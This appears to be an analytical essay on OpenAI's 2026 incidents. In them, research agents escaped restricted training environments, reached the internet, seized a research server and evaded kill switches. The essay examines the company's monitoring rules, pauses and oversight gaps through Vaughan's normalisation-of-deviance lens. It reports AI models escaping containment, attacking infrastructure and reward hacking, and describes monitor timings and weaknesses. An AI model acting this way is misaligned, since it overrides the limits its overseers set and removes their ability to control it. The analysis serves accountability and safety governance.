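Specialists in separate teams may understand each danger better, and Jain can in principle combine what they know. But the July incident was a hacking problem, a training problem and a network security problem at once. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories and may need several specialist teams. Dividing teams by subject makes it more important that one person has the job of noticing problems that fall between subjects. The reorganisation came after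 the attack, so it cannot have caused the attack.

### Two pauses and the new rules

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that this was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

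On 20 September another research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of network traffic. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October. No law required either pause, though OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny by then.

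The new rules put the burden of proof on staff who want to continue after a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the work. On 27 June the staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rules they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue, provided it counted as serious enough.

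OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, extends the idea to whole training runs. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Their quality will also depend on the people who review them, and a team that approves its own case may miss the same problems it overlooked when writing it.

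In October, OpenAI moved its frontier training into environments with no live internet connection. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and that their findings included new routes to the internet. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for weaknesses before resuming, but the results suggest that a model that keeps trying may well find others.

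In November, OpenAI described the whole system, which requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

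The mechanical part of stopping, at 35 seconds, was never the main delay. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to investigate, so the whole process could take an hour. That is still much faster than in July, when 23 days passed between the first security alert and the end of the tests. The automatic stop helps most because it doesn't rely on a tired engineer to make the right decision at night.

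In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs, so a job that uses 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more. Managers who are short of chips will be tempted to exempt work that looks routine, and OpenAI described the July tests as routine.

In October, METR reported that it had found several gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

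OpenAI has also agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company and set up a new process for staff to report safety problems. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported the process and six more incidents in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

### Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. All seven people aboard were killed.

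Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded that there was still enough margin for safety, and approved the next flight. The damage had surprised them in 1981, but by 1985 they treated it as a familiar and accepted risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them.

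Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. The pressure to fly had gradually changed what everyone considered reasonable, and the relevant information was scattered across so many offices that few people could see the pattern.

Ignoring a warning therefore counts as normalisation of deviance only if people see something that departs from what they expected, decide that it's acceptable, and then use that decision as the standard for the next case.

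### How well it fits OpenAI

The decision of 27 June looks most like normalisation. Staff saw agents doing something that the test's designers had not intended, understood at least part of it, and let the test continue. They could also class what they saw as reward hacking, the term researchers use when models cheat on their tasks. Models do this often, and OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models. Engineers who are used to seeing models cheat may not be alarmed when they cheat in a new way.

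But one decision by on-call staff doesn't establish a pattern, and outsiders don't know why they made it. In early July, responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the server. People don't treat a problem that way once they have come to accept it, though the responders may not have realised that agents were to blame. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, so they could not have got used to it.

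Also, only about six weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the attack, whereas NASA flew the shuttle for almost five years before the disaster. AI developers run so many experiments that their habits may form faster than NASA's did, but this is speculation.

Vaughan's point about scattered information fits much better. One team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders of the July response had not seen it either time. If they had all shared what they knew on 5 July, they might have realised the agents were likely to try again.

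The rival explanation is that this was an ordinary engineering failure. OpenAI had tested its sealed environment, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about, and when the engineers fixed one, the agents found another. OpenAI had not yet extended its monitors to every kind of test. Companies without a bad culture often make mistakes like these, and the escape of 20 September, after two months of security work, suggests that such models are hard to contain. OpenAI also paused immediately that day, which one would not expect from people who had come to accept escapes, although by then they had every reason to be careful.

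An engineering failure is a good explanation for how the agents got out, but a much weaker one for why the test continued after 27 June or why nobody passed on what the team had seen in May. On the public evidence, poor communication seems the most likely reason for those failures, though normalisation is a real possibility for the June decision. California's broader claim that OpenAI's culture put growth before safety might still be right, but the timeline alone doesn't establish it.

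### Evidence that would settle it

The documents and testimony that California and Delaware are seeking could separate the two explanations.

| Question | Answer that would suggest normalisation | Answer that would suggest an engineering failure |
|---|---|---|
| Why did staff let the test continue on 27 June? | They had seen similar behaviour before and it had done no harm | They wrongly believed the agents could not get any further |
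| What did the team do after seeing the message board in May? | It discussed the board and treated it as a harmless quirk | It did not understand what it had seen |
| When did staff learn about the 80 or more losses of control? | Mostly as they happened | Mostly when OpenAI searched its old records after July |
| What did the rules say about agents that reached the internet? | They required staff to stop the test, but people had fallen out of the habit | They did not cover the situation |

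The question about the 80 incidents is especially useful because the number alone is ambiguous. OpenAI searched the records of millions of model runs after the attack, and if it found most of the incidents only then, the high number partly reflects a thorough search. But the evidence of normalisation would be very strong if employees had known about dozens of them by June and carried on as before.

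Interviews would help in addition to documents. Vaughan relied heavily on both, which let her see how engineers had explained each decision before they knew how it would turn out. OpenAI's published account was written with hindsight and with lawyers involved. METR's independent investigation in August concentrated on the behaviour of the models rather than the staff. OpenAI first gave METR two days on its premises, then invited it back twice to look at more data.

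### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

There is no public evidence that anyone told the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the message board in May, the alert in June or the compromised server in early July.

OpenAI had said the SSC would oversee the investigation, but the technical report says little about the committee's role beyond stating that it provides independent oversight and that OpenAI's safety governance bodies reviewed the investigation and the repairs. OpenAI's announcement of the August pause doesn't mention the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the SSC demanded the pause, approved it or merely heard about it.

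OpenAI's rules may partly explain why the SSC was not involved earlier. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and only "in some cases" to models OpenAI uses internally. Nobody planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so it would not have gone through the launch decision that normally brings a model to a safety committee's attention.

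The SSC's part-time members could not have watched every test, and they shouldn't try to. But on 5 July, OpenAI knew that someone or something had taken full control of one of its research servers. If a rule had required OpenAI to report such an event to the SSC within a day, and to keep tests that relied on the server off until the committee agreed to restart them, someone outside management would have had a chance to ask who or what was responsible. In its new incident plan, OpenAI promises to settle which teams must respond and who can approve a restart, but it doesn't say when anyone must tell the SSC.
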